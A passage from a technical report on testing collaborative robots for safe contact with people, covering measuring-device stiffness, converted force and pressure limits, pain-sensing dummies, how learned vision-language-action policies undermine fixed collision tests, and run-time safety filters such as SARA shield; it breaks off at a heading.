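Behrens and Zimmermann chose this pad mainly because of the pressure film. A softer layer would copy the toe of the curve better, but the film creases on it and shows false pressure peaks. The 7 mm pad was firm enough to prevent creases in their collision tests, but with it the device cannot copy the toe at all. They call the lost energy small. Calculated from their two lines, it is about 18% of what the flesh absorbs up to the limit for the forearm muscle, and about 27% for the thigh and calf muscles. This error makes readings too high, so it slows robots down but does not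 endanger anybody.

On its own, the pad has a stiffness of about 130 N/mm under the small block. Combined with the springs in series, it gives:

- 25 × 130 ÷ 155 ≈ 21 N/mm for the 25 N/mm spring;
- 75 × 130 ÷ 205 ≈ 48 N/mm for the 75 N/mm spring;
- 150 × 130 ÷ 280 ≈ 70 N/mm for the 150 N/mm spring.

Behrens and Zimmermann measured stiffnesses of 21.0, 47.5 and 73.9 N/mm. IFA's *Development and evaluation of a metrological concept for collaborative robots*, a summary of the project, describes the reduction in stiffness as slight. That is fair for the soft springs, but the stiffest spring loses half its stiffness.

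The table compares the steep part of the tissue curves with the springs that DGUV currently recommends and with the new scheme.

| Body location | Tissue (N/mm) | DGUV spring (N/mm) | New spring (N/mm) | New spring with pad (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 233 | 150 | 150 | 74 |
| Middle of the shin | 144 | 60 | 150 | 74 |
| Pelvic bone | 78 | 25 | 150 | 74 |
| Forefinger pad | 67 | 75 | 150 | 74 |
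| Back of the hand | 48 | 75 | 75 | 48 |
| Forearm muscle | 21 | 40 | 25 | 21 |
| Thigh muscle | 12 | 50 | 25 | 21 |
| Abdomen | 1.7 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The new scheme matches the forearm and the back of the hand almost exactly. It also improves the match for the pelvis, where the recommended 25 N/mm spring is far too soft. According to the tissue curve, a blow that reaches the proposed limit of 150 N on the pelvic bone would measure only about 84 N on a device with that spring and the 7 mm pad.

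### Why hard body parts are a problem

Behrens and Zimmermann allowed the tissue to be up to 25% stiffer than the device, so the force on a person could be about 12% higher than the reading. Their rule requires the device to have at least 80% of the reference slope, which is slightly stricter than the 75% in ISO's draft.

The shin and the forehead break the rule by a wide margin. The shin is 94% stiffer than the stiffest device, and the forehead is more than three times as stiff as that device. A stiffer spring would not solve this, because the pad would limit the device's stiffness to 130 N/mm even if the spring were perfectly rigid.

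The forehead reaches 130 N after absorbing about 0.04 J. If the head were trapped, the 12 kg robot from the earlier examples would deliver that energy at 0.08 m/s. The device absorbs nearly three times as much energy before reaching the same force. A blow that measures 130 N on the device would therefore produce about 230 N on a forehead, and one that measures 270 N would produce about 370 N on a shin.

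The mismatch is smaller for a broad tool, because the pad is stiffer when the load covers more of it. For the shin, a tester could also measure force in a separate run without the pad, because the bare spring's stiffness of 150 N/mm is close to the shin's 144 N/mm. However, hard metal contact may add vibrations. Even the bare spring is too soft to represent the forehead.

On soft parts of the body, the error goes the opposite way and the device reads too high. The device is more than five times as stiff as the abdomen, and it would read about 316 N for a blow that loads the thigh to its limit of 220 N. A company might slow a robot considerably because of that reading, even though the force on the thigh was within the limit.

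A company that owns only two devices, with springs of 25 and 150 N/mm, loses little accuracy overall. The total squared error across all the body locations rises from 2.60 to 3.00. But the company would then test the back of the hand with the 150 N/mm spring, which reads about 24% too high for that location.

### Converting a limit by absorbed energy

A tester can change the limit instead of the spring. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a spreadsheet with a short guide, calculates the reading a given device should show when it has absorbed as much energy as the body part would at its limit.

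The table counts energy only from the point at which the robot can detect the contact. IFA sets this detection threshold, F_D, at 50 N unless the user changes it. Between F_D and the limit F_max, the body part absorbs an energy E, which is the area under its force-depth curve. A device of stiffness k absorbs the same energy when its force has risen from F_D to a new value, F_new:

E = (F_new² − F_D²) ÷ 2k

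Solving for the new limit gives:

F_new = √(F_D² + 2kE)

In IFA's example, a workplace robot could hit somebody's hand or arm. The company has two devices, one with a 75 N/mm spring and one with a 25 N/mm spring, both with the 7 mm pad. For each region, the tester looks for the body location with the lowest converted limit, which IFA calls the critical test point.

On the hand, this is the back of the hand. The calculation, with energies in millijoules (1 mJ is 1 N acting over 1 mm), is:

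- From 50 N to the end of the toe at 69.5 N, the hand absorbs (69.5² − 50²) ÷ (2 × 28.2) ≈ 41 mJ.
- From there to 250 N, it absorbs (250² − 69.5²) ÷ (2 × 48) ≈ 601 mJ.
- The new limit is √(50² + 2 × 47.6 × 642) ≈ 252 N, which the table rounds to 250 N.

The limit hardly changes because the device and the hand are almost equally stiff. Setting the detection threshold to zero would raise the result by only about 3 N.

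On the arm, the table gives 150 N for the 25 N/mm device. This matches the bone just above the elbow, which has a limit of 160 N and a stiffness of 23.7 N/mm. As the force rises from 50 to 160 N, that spot absorbs about 487 mJ, and the device absorbs the same amount by about 152 N. The deltoid has a lower limit of 130 N, but it is so soft that its converted limit is about 175 N, so a tester who picked the lowest limit on the arm would have chosen the wrong place.

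The same formula lowers the permitted reading for hard body parts. On the 150 N/mm device, the forehead's limit would fall from 130 to about 83 N and the shin's from 270 to about 190 N. On the 10 N/mm device, the abdomen's limit would rise from 80 to about 154 N. Raising a limit carries more risk than lowering one, and IFA warns that conversions between very different stiffnesses are possible but not always biomechanically useful, so the abdomen's higher figure should not be used to justify harder contact.

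### Why one stiff device is not always cautious

The table doesn't account for how the robot's controller reacts. A stiff spring builds up force quickly, so a robot that senses contact by force detects the collision early. Soft flesh gives way for longer, and the motors may keep pushing during that time. IFA has found that the effective mass of many robots rises on softer devices, and it recommends measuring at least once with a hard setting and once with a soft one.

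This weakens the case for using the 75 N/mm spring for every body part, which DGUV permits if the robot cannot reach the head or neck. According to IFA's project summary, companies often measure with only the two hardest springs. IFA says a wrong assessment leads to unsuitable safety settings, which may put more than the permissible load on a person.

IFA tested the five settings on a pendulum and three robot models. In its example measurements, light robots could reach up to 400 mm/s for blunt contact with the hand and arm, but only lower speeds with heavier effective masses or semi-sharp edges.

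### What the converted pressures mean

The table also gives pressure limits of 205 N/cm² for the back of the hand and 145 N/cm² for the arm. IFA calculates them by dividing a converted force by a fixed area of 0.85 cm², which it derived from the study data for the small block. This smooths out extreme values. The user can instead average the pressure over 1.2 cm², which lowers the result by about 29%.

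A tester could now find three different impact limits for the back of the hand: 205 N/cm² in the conversion table, 380 N/cm² in ISO/TS 15066 for the non-dominant hand, and 470 N/cm² proposed by Behrens and colleagues. A robot with a reading of 300 N/cm² would fail the first and pass the other two. The smoothed limit suits smoothed readings, so comparing it with a raw peak from fine pressure film would make the contact seem more severe than it is. IFA notes that the areas may depend on the sensor's filter and resolution.

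### Pig feet, leather and adjustable springs

Some researchers have used stand-ins that copy more than force and depth. The pig feet that Kirschner and colleagues used to collect injury data in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* have the most lifelike skin. The dew claws, the small toes at the back of the foot, stood in for fingers, and the middle of the foot stood in for the back of a hand. The pendulum that struck them represented a robot with an effective mass of 3 to 9 kg.

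In tests on dead tissue, 333 of 714 valid blows at up to 2 m/s cut the skin, and 19 damaged tendon or bone. A measuring device made of a spring and pad cannot detect cuts, but tests on dead tissue give no information about pain or bruising.

Kirschner and colleagues chose pig feet because their anatomy resembles that of human hands, but they say the results still need to be compared with human hands. Pig skin is between 1 and 6 mm thick, while the skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 mm thick. Even in the lighter of two set-ups, the pendulum that held the foot had an effective mass of 2.6 kg, more than four times the 0.6 kg that ISO/TS 15066 gives for a hand. In the spring model, a 6 kg robot would hit a 0.6 kg hand with only about 55% of the force with which it would hit this pendulum. The force readings are also rough because the sensor took only 300 per second and could not measure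 above 500 N.

*A tool for the evaluation of human lower arm injury* describes a mechanical lower arm that copies how a relaxed arm moves when something hits it. Its developers struck the device and a human volunteer in the same way, and the responses agreed very well. They then tested the device with two robots. Comparing the device with a person is a more direct check than anatomical likeness, and it covers the movement that a fixed spring leaves out, but the comparison used only one volunteer.

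The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses leather as a substitute for skin. NIST (2019) describes a test rig that drops a weight of about 3 kg, fitted with a 5 × 6 mm tool, onto a sample on a plate supported by steel springs. The leather is chrome-tanned cowhide about 1.1 mm thick, roughly half as thick as the skin on the back of a hand. According to D'Antona and colleagues, the operator can adjust the stiffness under the sample, and the rig lets small manufacturers study impacts without expensive biological tests.

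The device with rotating M-shaped springs has almost no stiffness at one end of its range and is stiffest when the springs lie flat. Its designers chose the M shape after simulating stress and deformation in three other designs and asking spring manufacturers what they could make.

Those simulations checked only the steel, not how closely the device matches human tissue. That match depends on the stiffness the tester selects, so an adjustable device needs the corridors as much as an ordinary one does. The adjustable device's maximum stiffness of about 60 N/mm is too low for a hand according to DGUV's table, but would be enough for the palm (52 N/mm) and the back of the hand (48 N/mm) according to the volunteers' curves. The low end of its range could be more useful, since no spring in IFA's scheme is nearly as soft as the abdomen.

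### Dummies that sense pain

A pain-sensing dummy measures pressure inside the artificial flesh instead of on its surface. *An Evaluation Technology of Safe Contact with Humans for Collaborative Robot* (Pungrasmi, 2019) presents one from Panasonic that represents an arm. It has soft layers for the skin and for the fat and muscle, and a hard core for the bone. A pressure sensor under the skin represents superficial pain, and another on the bone represents deep pain.

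Panasonic first checked that the dummy deforms like a real arm by slowly pressing a 14 mm block into it and into the forearms of 15 men. The men were 30 to 50 years old, 165 to 175 cm tall and of standard build. In a second experiment, the team recorded the force at which blocks of several sizes began to cause pain, then pressed the dummy with the same forces and measured the pressures inside it. The pressure under the skin was high with the smallest block, but the pressure on the bone did not differ significantly between block sizes.

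This second result is promising because a useful deep-pain sensor should show a fairly constant pressure at the onset of pain. The surface force, by contrast, changes with the size of the block. But the test covered only slow pressing on one part of the arm. Pungrasmi says impacts, other body parts, women, older people and children still need to be tested. The readings also cannot be compared directly with the limits in ISO/TS 15066, which apply to pressure on the surface of the body.

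Lucas and colleagues also recommend two layers, but say that limits for superficial pain would be enough on their own because they are always much lower than those for deep pain. If so, the deep sensor would help explain why a contact hurts but would not affect whether the robot passes. Their results with the medium block do not support their claim, because numbing the skin made no clear difference.

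Later work has moved towards simpler dummies. In *Evaluation of Biofidelity and a Proposal for Simplification* (2021), Hirata, Shimaoka and colleagues assessed how closely a human-inspired safety dummy resembles people and proposed a simpler version. Panasonic's *Helping to Make Automated Workplaces Safer* (2021) describes an artificial finger that the company developed with Toyota. It has a rigid core in silicone-based flesh, and an operator pushes it into the gaps of a machine to see what would happen to a real finger. The article mentions no comparison with human fingers, and no standard required such a test at the time.

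### Which readings to trust

Force readings are most reliable for the back of the hand and the forearm, if the tester uses the new springs. At these two sites, the device matches the tissue to within a few per cent, and the curves come from 40 volunteers. The remaining error is probably no larger than the 5 to 10% difference between devices.

On the thigh, calf and abdomen, a pass is more informative than a fail because the device is stiffer than the flesh. A robot that stays within the limit on the softest suitable spring is probably gentle enough, while one that exceeds it may only need a better test. On the forehead and shin, a pass is weak evidence that the robot is gentle enough unless the tester has lowered the limit to allow for the pad.

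Peak pressure is the least reliable measurement, especially for soft parts of the body. The volunteer limits depend on estimated corner pressures, and the pad mainly serves to keep the film flat. Nobody has shown that it spreads the load under an edge as skin and fat do. If a gripper has narrow edges, rounding them off is more useful than determining whether the film shows 190 or 210 N/cm².

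## What a learned policy does to a test built on known motions

Rounding a gripper's edges helps only if the gripper is what hits someone. In an ordinary installation, the tester knows what would hit a person because the robot repeats one program with the same parts. A vision-language-action model instead generates the robot's motions as it goes, from camera images and a written instruction such as "tidy the bench". A robot controlled this way might pick up a screwdriver that nobody listed in the risk assessment.

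The usual collision test takes five things as given:

- the robot repeats its path;
- the tester knows where the robot could touch a person;
- the tools and workpieces are known;
- the robot has a known top speed;
- the software stays the same after approval.

A learned policy can break all five, some more easily than others.

### Paths and contact points

Placing the measuring device on the robot's path works only if the robot takes that path again. In simulation, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (*LIBERO-Safety*, 2026) trained a policy called π0.5 on motions that curved around obstacles on a table, and then removed the obstacles. The policy took a direct route to its target instead of repeating the curves, which was sensible with the obstacles gone, but a device on the curved route would have measured nothing.

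The points where the robot could hit a person change with its path. The screwdriver might lie close to the robot's base one day and at the far edge of the bench the next, and the force of a collision at the same speed can more than double between two such places. A collision-force map could cover the whole bench in advance, but it would apply only to the tool and direction used to make it.

### The screwdriver in the gripper

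Suppose the 12 kg robot from the earlier examples passed its tests with a rounded gripper finger that touches a hand over 2 cm². It now holds a screwdriver with the blade pointing forwards. The screwdriver weighs perhaps 100 g, so it hardly changes the robot's effective mass or the force of a blow. But the tip measures only 6 × 1 mm, or 0.06 cm², so at 100 N the average pressure rises from 50 N/cm² under the finger to about 1,670 N/cm² under the tip.

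The impact limit for the back of the non-dominant hand is 380 N/cm², so the tip could press with no more than 380 × 0.06 ≈ 23 N. In the spring model, the permitted speed for a trapped hand falls from 0.30 to about 0.02 m/s, and for a free hand from 1.35 to 0.11 m/s. A tester who measured only force would miss the change, because the load cell would read almost the same for the finger and the screwdriver.

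Even the lower speeds are not safe, because a blade can pierce the skin and the limits come from volunteers pressed with blunt or rounded objects. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, say that sharp contact and contact through a tool need additional criteria. Slowing the robot and testing again, the tester's usual remedy, therefore does not help, and somebody has to keep the exposed blade away from people.

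The robot may also pick up a screwdriver when told to fetch something else. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) describe a simulated robot that was meant to put a chocolate pudding in a basket but put in a carton of juice instead. Cui and colleagues saw policies take a firm, collision-free grip on the wrong object when several looked alike. A list of the objects named in the instructions therefore leaves out others that the robot might hold.

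### Top speed

A known top speed is the easiest assumption to keep. The robot's safety controller can cap the speed whatever the policy commands, and the tester can test at that speed. But if the cap applies to a point on the gripper, the tip of a screwdriver 20 cm further out can move faster. A wrist turning at 90° per second adds about 0.3 m/s at the tip, as much as the impact limit permits in total for a trapped hand.

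The speed at contact can also vary from one run to the next. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to train a robot to take small objects from a person's palm. Adding random variation to the policy's actions in simulation sometimes made the gripper speed up suddenly when it was already close to the hand.

### What still works

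When a neural network generates the robot's motions, the weak point of the test is the choice of test points, because a plan with 24 rows no longer covers what the robot will do. The physics of the collision, the measuring device's response and the contact limits are the same as for motions written by an engineer.

However, a policy's commands may also affect the contact after it begins, depending on how long it lasts. Pagliarani and colleagues include these commands in their equation for contact, along with the robot's inertia, the shape of the contact and the person's tissue. The policies that Mensah and Kress-Gazit tested issued 20 commands per second, or one every 50 milliseconds. In the spring model, a blow to a free hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds, so the peak has usually passed before the next command arrives. During a pinch, about ten new commands arrive in the first half-second,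 and they may make the robot press harder or let go.

### How much a run of clean trials proves

If nobody can list the contacts in advance, an obvious remedy is to let the policy work, measure many contacts and count how often one exceeds a limit. The result is a statistical bound. Suppose the true share of excessive contacts is p. The chance that n independent trials show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

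(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials with no excessive contact, up to 1% of contacts could still be excessive. A single excessive contact among the 300 would raise that figure to about 1.6%. To show that fewer than one contact in 100,000 is excessive, a tester would need 300,000 trials with no excessive contact, which would take about seven months of continuous testing at one trial a minute.

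The calculation also depends on the trials resembling the work the robot will do later. If a screwdriver lies on the bench in only one tidying job out of 500, there is a 55% chance that 300 randomly chosen jobs never include it. A tester can put screwdrivers on the bench and run a separate series of trials with them, but this only works for hazards somebody has thought of.

Repeated trials with the same person may not be independent. Mulkana and colleagues ran 360 handovers with a real robot, and the force stayed below 10 N in all of them. If the trials are treated as independent, the upper bound on the share of handovers above 10 N is 0.8%. But only 12 people took part, with 30 handovers each, and the forces differed noticeably from person to person. For the share of people who might regularly experience more than 10 N, the sample size is 12 and the upper bound is about 22%.

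A count of contacts over the limit also ignores how far over they were. Against a limit of 280 N, contacts of 281 N and 900 N each count as one failure, although the second could do far more harm. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a single force spike may outweigh many normal trials. Passes differ too, since a hundred readings around 100 N are more reassuring than a hundred around 270 N. Testers should therefore keep the measured forces and pressures, not just the number of passes.

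### Retraining and new settings

Clean trials apply only to the version of the policy that produced them. COVR already requires a new validation after any program change, and retraining changes the program in a way nobody can read line by line.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, retrained π0.5 on 607 pairs of simulated runs, each pair showing a safe and an unsafe way of completing the same task. The share of runs that met all their safety rules rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three separate retrainings. The best reached 94.5%, although the three differed only in their random starting values. The share of tasks completed fell only slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. A company that tracked only completed tasks would hardly have noticed this improvement in safety, or a decline.

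Changing the training reward can have a much larger effect. When Mulkana and colleagues rewarded their simulated robot only for reaching the hand, 52% of runs exceeded their 50 N force threshold. Adding a reward for gentle contact reduced this to 13%, and further rewards for smooth, well-paced motion reduced it to 0.2%.

The effect also appears on real hardware. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) pushed against the arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot under three differently trained policies. Moving the arm took a peak force of 51 N with one policy and 25 N with another. With their own policy, set to a limit of 10 N, it took between 5 and 15 N. The robot was the same each time, so testing its arm under one policy would have poorly predicted the forces under the others.

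A new setting can matter even if the software stays the same. Cui and colleagues found that rearranging the objects on a simulated table raised the collision rate of π0.5 from 2.7% to 6.3%, while its success rate fell by less than two percentage points. If they ran 150 trials per setting, as their usual procedure implies, there were about 4 collisions before the change and 9 or 10 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is still a good reason to repeat the test when a company moves the robot to another bench. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise argues that evidence about a policy alone cannot establish conformity with the standards, which depends on the whole system under its operating conditions.

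### Searching for the worst case

Most of the time in random trials goes to harmless situations. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, searched directly for dangerous ones. They put a simulated worker into a model of a workplace and rewarded an algorithm for steering the worker into harm.

At each step, the worker makes one of 36 movements, each combining one of six ways of walking with one of six ways of holding the upper body. A run has eight steps of 0.2 seconds, so there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences. The program checks at every step whether the worker's arm could reach the robot, for example around the end of a fence. It records a hazard if the worker touches the moving robot and the formula in ISO/TS 15066 gives a force above the limit for that body part.

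Trying every sequence would take far too long, so the team used Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a tree of the sequences tried and returns more often to branches that came close to danger, while still exploring new ones.

People who had not helped develop the method built six test workplaces, each with one deliberate flaw. In one, a worker could walk around the sensor mat that was meant to stop the robot. Huck and colleagues searched each workplace ten times, with up to 320 attempts per search. The tree search missed the flaw in one of the 60 searches, and a purely random search missed it in seven.

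In the case closest to the screwdriver, a robot slowed down outside its cell, but its speed limit didn't account for the heavy workpiece it carried. The tree search found this flaw after an average of 25 attempts, while random search took 71.

As built, however, the method would probably miss the danger from the screwdriver. It compares only force with the limits, and a light screwdriver barely changes the force. The program would need data on the shape of whatever the robot is holding and would have to check pressure as well.

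The method also assumes that the robot always reacts the same way to the same human action. A simulator can sometimes meet this assumption. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran 47 successful runs of one policy, each rerun matched the original exactly up to the moment of success. On a real bench, the light and the position of the objects differ slightly each time, so a tester would have to repeat each dangerous sequence to see how often it leads to a hard blow. The search would also have to vary the objects and the instructions as well as the worker's movements.

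Huck and colleagues expect their approach to be useful for systems that contain neural networks, because it can be used without knowing how the robot's software works. They stress that it can find hazards but cannot prove that there are none. Some of the hazards it reports are false alarms, because it counts contact with a robot that is moving away from the worker. For a learned policy, it is probably best used to propose test points, which a tester can check with a real measuring device.

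### Benchmarks that count collisions and benchmarks that measure force

Most safety tests of learned policies take place in simulation, and some do not measure contact. Cui and colleagues count collisions without measuring force, so a light brush and a hard blow get the same score. Their tests include simulated human hands holding objects. In the hardest of these, with unfamiliar objects and hand positions, π0.5 collided in 10% of trials. That is a useful warning about how often contact might happen, but it cannot be used to judge whether the contact would hurt.

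In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested whether models that interpret images can recognise a collision or warn of one about to happen. They did not measure force either. The best model scored 56% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, and an expert human reached 74% on the same clips.

Fan and colleagues recorded simulated force when they evaluated 24 policies on household and tabletop tasks, with a ceiling of 200 N as a rough substitute for the limits in ISO/TS 15066. The 15 tabletop policies that completed more than 90% of their tasks still broke at least one safety rule in 18 to 28% of runs. Not all of these violations were forceful contacts, because the rules also cover tilting a held object or nudging a nearby object. The scenes contained no people, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge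 that their simulator smooths out brief peaks in force.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit applied the 140 N limit for pinching a hand to a task in which a simulated robot turns on a stove and puts a coffee pot on it. Two policies succeeded in 49 and 50 of 50 runs, but exceeded 140 N in 42 and 47 of those successes. Each time they exceeded it, a robot finger was pressing the stove button.

A second rule allowed up to 280 N, provided that any force above 140 N dropped back within half a second, which resembles COVR's rule for trapped body parts. Under this rule, 15 and 12 of the successful runs still failed, mostly because the robot kept pressing. The stove's rigid button may produce higher forces than a hand would. Even so, the result shows that a policy can complete nearly every task while using forces that would be unacceptable on a person.

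These readings are also too infrequent to judge an impact. The monitor took one reading per command, or 20 per second, whereas DGUV recommends at least 1,000 per second. A blow to a trapped hand that peaks after 20 milliseconds could begin and end between two readings.

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) sets a stricter threshold of 30 N on the force measured by a simulated sensor in the robot's wrist, but this threshold is meant to protect objects and the robot. A run fails only after three readings in a row above the threshold, so that sensor noise does not end it. In a collision with a person, this rule could miss a single short peak in force that causes pain.

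A better simulation would need a more realistic model of the person. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) points out that existing systems do not combine soft flesh, joints that give way when pushed and calibrated contact forces in one test.

### Forces measured on real robots

A few studies have measured contact on hardware while a learned policy drove the robot. In *Opt2VLA* (2026), a humanoid wiped a surface, pushed a box on a shelf and lifted a box, with 30 trials per task. Separate force sensors recorded the contact, and the policy had no access to their readings. A collision test also needs sensors that the policy can't read, but the robot in this study touched only objects.

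Mulkana and colleagues measured contact with people in 360 handovers. A sensor in the robot's wrist recorded the force on the palm, which stayed below 7 N in 95% of trials. An added energy limit kept the robot slow, so the result does not describe the policy alone. Participants had been told to be careful, and some adjusted their hands slightly to help the robot complete the pickup.

Of the objects tested, a cylinder and a screw produced the highest typical forces and a cube the lowest. The team did not measure pressure, which matters most for the screw. If its point pressed into the palm with 5 N over 0.02 cm², the pressure would be 250 N/cm², close to the Mainz pain value for the palm, even though the force would seem trivial.

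Lu and colleagues came closest to a full contact test, because they measured both force and pressure as their humanoid hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure pads, sometimes from a deliberately misaligned position. With the limit set to 10 N, the forces stayed bounded in both positions, while two other policies produced higher and less predictable forces or could not sustain the hug. Across their real-world tests, the force occasionally exceeded the chosen limit by 1 to 3 N. The pads had 40 sensing points, each treated as 6 × 6 mm. That resolution is adequate for a padded arm but would average out the peak pressure under a screwdriver tip. A hug is also slow and intentional, so the test provides little evidence about accidental blows.

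None of these studies used a learned policy to drive a robot into a spring-loaded measuring device of the kind used for workplace approval. One difficulty is that the device does not look like a hand, so a policy guided by cameras might steer around it or try to tidy it away. A tester could instead record the policy's motions on an ordinary bench, choose the fastest and most awkward ones, and replay them as a fixed program with the device in the way and the same screwdriver in the gripper. The replay would make the first impact repeatable but would not show how the policy reacts after contact, so pinching would need a separate test with the policy running.

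## Keeping contact within limits whatever the policy commands

A policy can issue any command, but the safety controller can stop the robot if it exceeds set limits. These limits and stops are called safety functions, and they work independently of the task software. The main way to handle unpredictable motion is therefore to test the robot at the highest speed and force its safety functions permit. If the robot passes, it should also pass under gentler commands, and retraining the policy does not change the result.

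### Testing at the safety limits

This kind of test doesn't need the policy. The tester can write a simple program that drives the robot into the measuring device at the robot's speed limit and keeps commanding it forward after contact, so that only a safety function can end the push. This is close to the worst thing a policy could do during a pinch, and a replay of recorded motions cannot reproduce it.

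A single speed cap has to be low enough for every place the robot can reach. According to the collision-force map for the UR10e, a downward blow at low heights exceeds the 280 N impact limit for a hand at speeds above about 0.14 m/s close to the base and 0.31 m/s further out. If a safety function keeps the robot at least 0.70 m from the base, the cap can rise from about 0.14 m/s to about 0.20 m/s.

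The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for robot makers, covers both kinds of limit. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's safety functions for monitoring speed, restricting the robot's space in software, and limiting its stopping time and distance. The tester still has to measure hits in other directions, hits from the elbow, and hits with the heaviest load and narrowest surface allowed.

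A constant speed cap reduces production. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a robot capped at 0.25 m/s covered only 38.5% of the path it would have covered at full speed. Even that cap is too high for some robots. In the spring model, an arm with an effective mass above about 17 kg would exceed 280 N on a trapped hand at that speed.

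### From the policy's command to the motors

A command passes through several stages, each with its own delay:

1. The policy turns camera images into a batch of short movements. In one set-up used by Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, each movement lasted 33 milliseconds and the robot carried out six before the policy processed new images, which took about 0.2 seconds.
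2. The motion controller converts these movements into commands for the joints, typically hundreds of times a second.
3. The safety controller compares the measured motion with its limits and triggers a stop if the robot exceeds one.
4. The motors and brakes bring the arm to rest.

A speed cap reduces the first force peak because it acts before contact. A stop triggered by contact usually comes too late to reduce that peak, which in the earlier example occurs after about 4 milliseconds on a free hand and 20 on a trapped one. The stop that Thumm and colleagues used took up to 100 milliseconds to react, and they regard such stops mainly as a way to reduce the squeezing that follows. Padding such as AIRSKIN can give an emergency stop more time to act by making the impact last longer.

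### Calculating a safe speed during motion

A fixed cap slows the robot even when the room is empty. A run-time filter avoids this by checking each command against the current positions of the robot and nearby people, and changing the command if it is unsafe.

Some filters are meant to stop the robot before anyone can touch it. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) assumes a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a minimum distance of 0.25 m. With those values, an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 0.55 seconds and 0.35 m to stop. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 0.88 m in that time, so the robot has to start reacting when the person is still about 1.5 m away.

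In simulation, a conventional filter based on this kind of calculation let the robot complete 41 laps of its task in just over four hours. A filter that could steer the arm around the person completed 994, but it often strayed from the planned path. A version that also limited how far the arm could stray reduced the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real UR10e. If this version can't find a safe command, it brakes the arm as hard as the motors allow.

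These steering filters use a control barrier function, a formula for how quickly a safety margin may shrink. If *h* is the margin, such as the distance to a person minus the minimum distance, the filter enforces:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

With α = 2 per second, a 10 cm margin may shrink by at most 20 cm/s and a 1 cm margin by at most 2 cm/s. The robot therefore slows as it gets closer. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the policy's original command.

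Other filters allow contact but limit the energy behind it. Zanella and colleagues describe virtual energy tanks, which track in software how much energy a controller may still put into the robot. When the tank is empty, the controller cannot add any more. The starting amount is critical because a tank too full to run out doesn't restrict the robot. Even with a limit on total energy, the robot can still release that energy suddenly, so some designs also limit power.

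### Distinguishing a trapped hand from a free one

Thumm and colleagues built a filter called SARA shield that works out whether the robot could trap a body part or only push it away, and sets the limit accordingly. In each control cycle, it does the following:

1. It plans the next short movement, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path.
2. It calculates all the space that the robot and each body part could occupy until the robot has stopped.
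3. Where these spaces overlap, it checks whether the robot could trap the body part against a fixed object or between two of its own links.
4. It compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that kind of contact.

If the plan passes, the robot makes the next movement; otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. A robot that starts from a safe standstill therefore always has a checked way to stop.

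SARA shield rules out trapping if the gap is wider than the body part or if every point on the robot link is moving away from the surface. It checks every point because part of the link could swing towards the surface even while the closest point moves away. If two hands could be caught together, it adds their thicknesses and applies the lower of their energy limits.

The table shows the energy limits for a hand and the speeds they would allow an arm with an effective mass of 12 kg.

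| Shape that hits the hand | Trapped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.29 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.29 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.09 m/s) | 2.0 J (0.58 m/s) |
| Edge | 0.02 J (0.06 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.25 m/s) |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J (0.14 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.39 m/s) |

These limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand twice as fast as a blunt surface, which makes little sense for a person. It happens because the blunt limits come from a draft of ISO 10218-2, while those for the other shapes are based on damage to pig feet. The blunt limit for a free hand is also very cautious because it counts all of the robot's energy; the speed formula would allow 1.35 m/s.

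### What the SARA experiments found

To measure how much different safety methods slow a robot's work, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary robot. They then simulated how far the robot would have got along its path under each one. The table shows the average results with a blunt tool, relative to a robot with no protection.

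| Method | Path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when a person is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapped | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

SARA shield therefore reduced the robot's progress by about 7%. A real Schunk arm with a person working beside it achieved 93.7% with SARA shield and 55.9% when it had to stop before any contact. The simulated gain from distinguishing trapped from free contact is puzzling for a blunt tool, because the limits for blunt contact are the same in both cases.

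The team also drove the arm into a Pilz measuring device, using four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. None of the 100 blows exceeded its force limit. This is good evidence that the speed calculation works for trapped body parts. However, the team entered the body part's position by hand, so the test did not cover errors in tracking people.

To test free contact, the team had the arm hit a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg and used the height of the pendulum's swing to calculate the energy it received. This was always below the limit. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the robot's energy was also within the limit, but a pendulum can receive much less energy than the robot had. If two equal masses collide and move on together, the one that was at rest gets a quarter of the original energy.

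### Filters for learned policies

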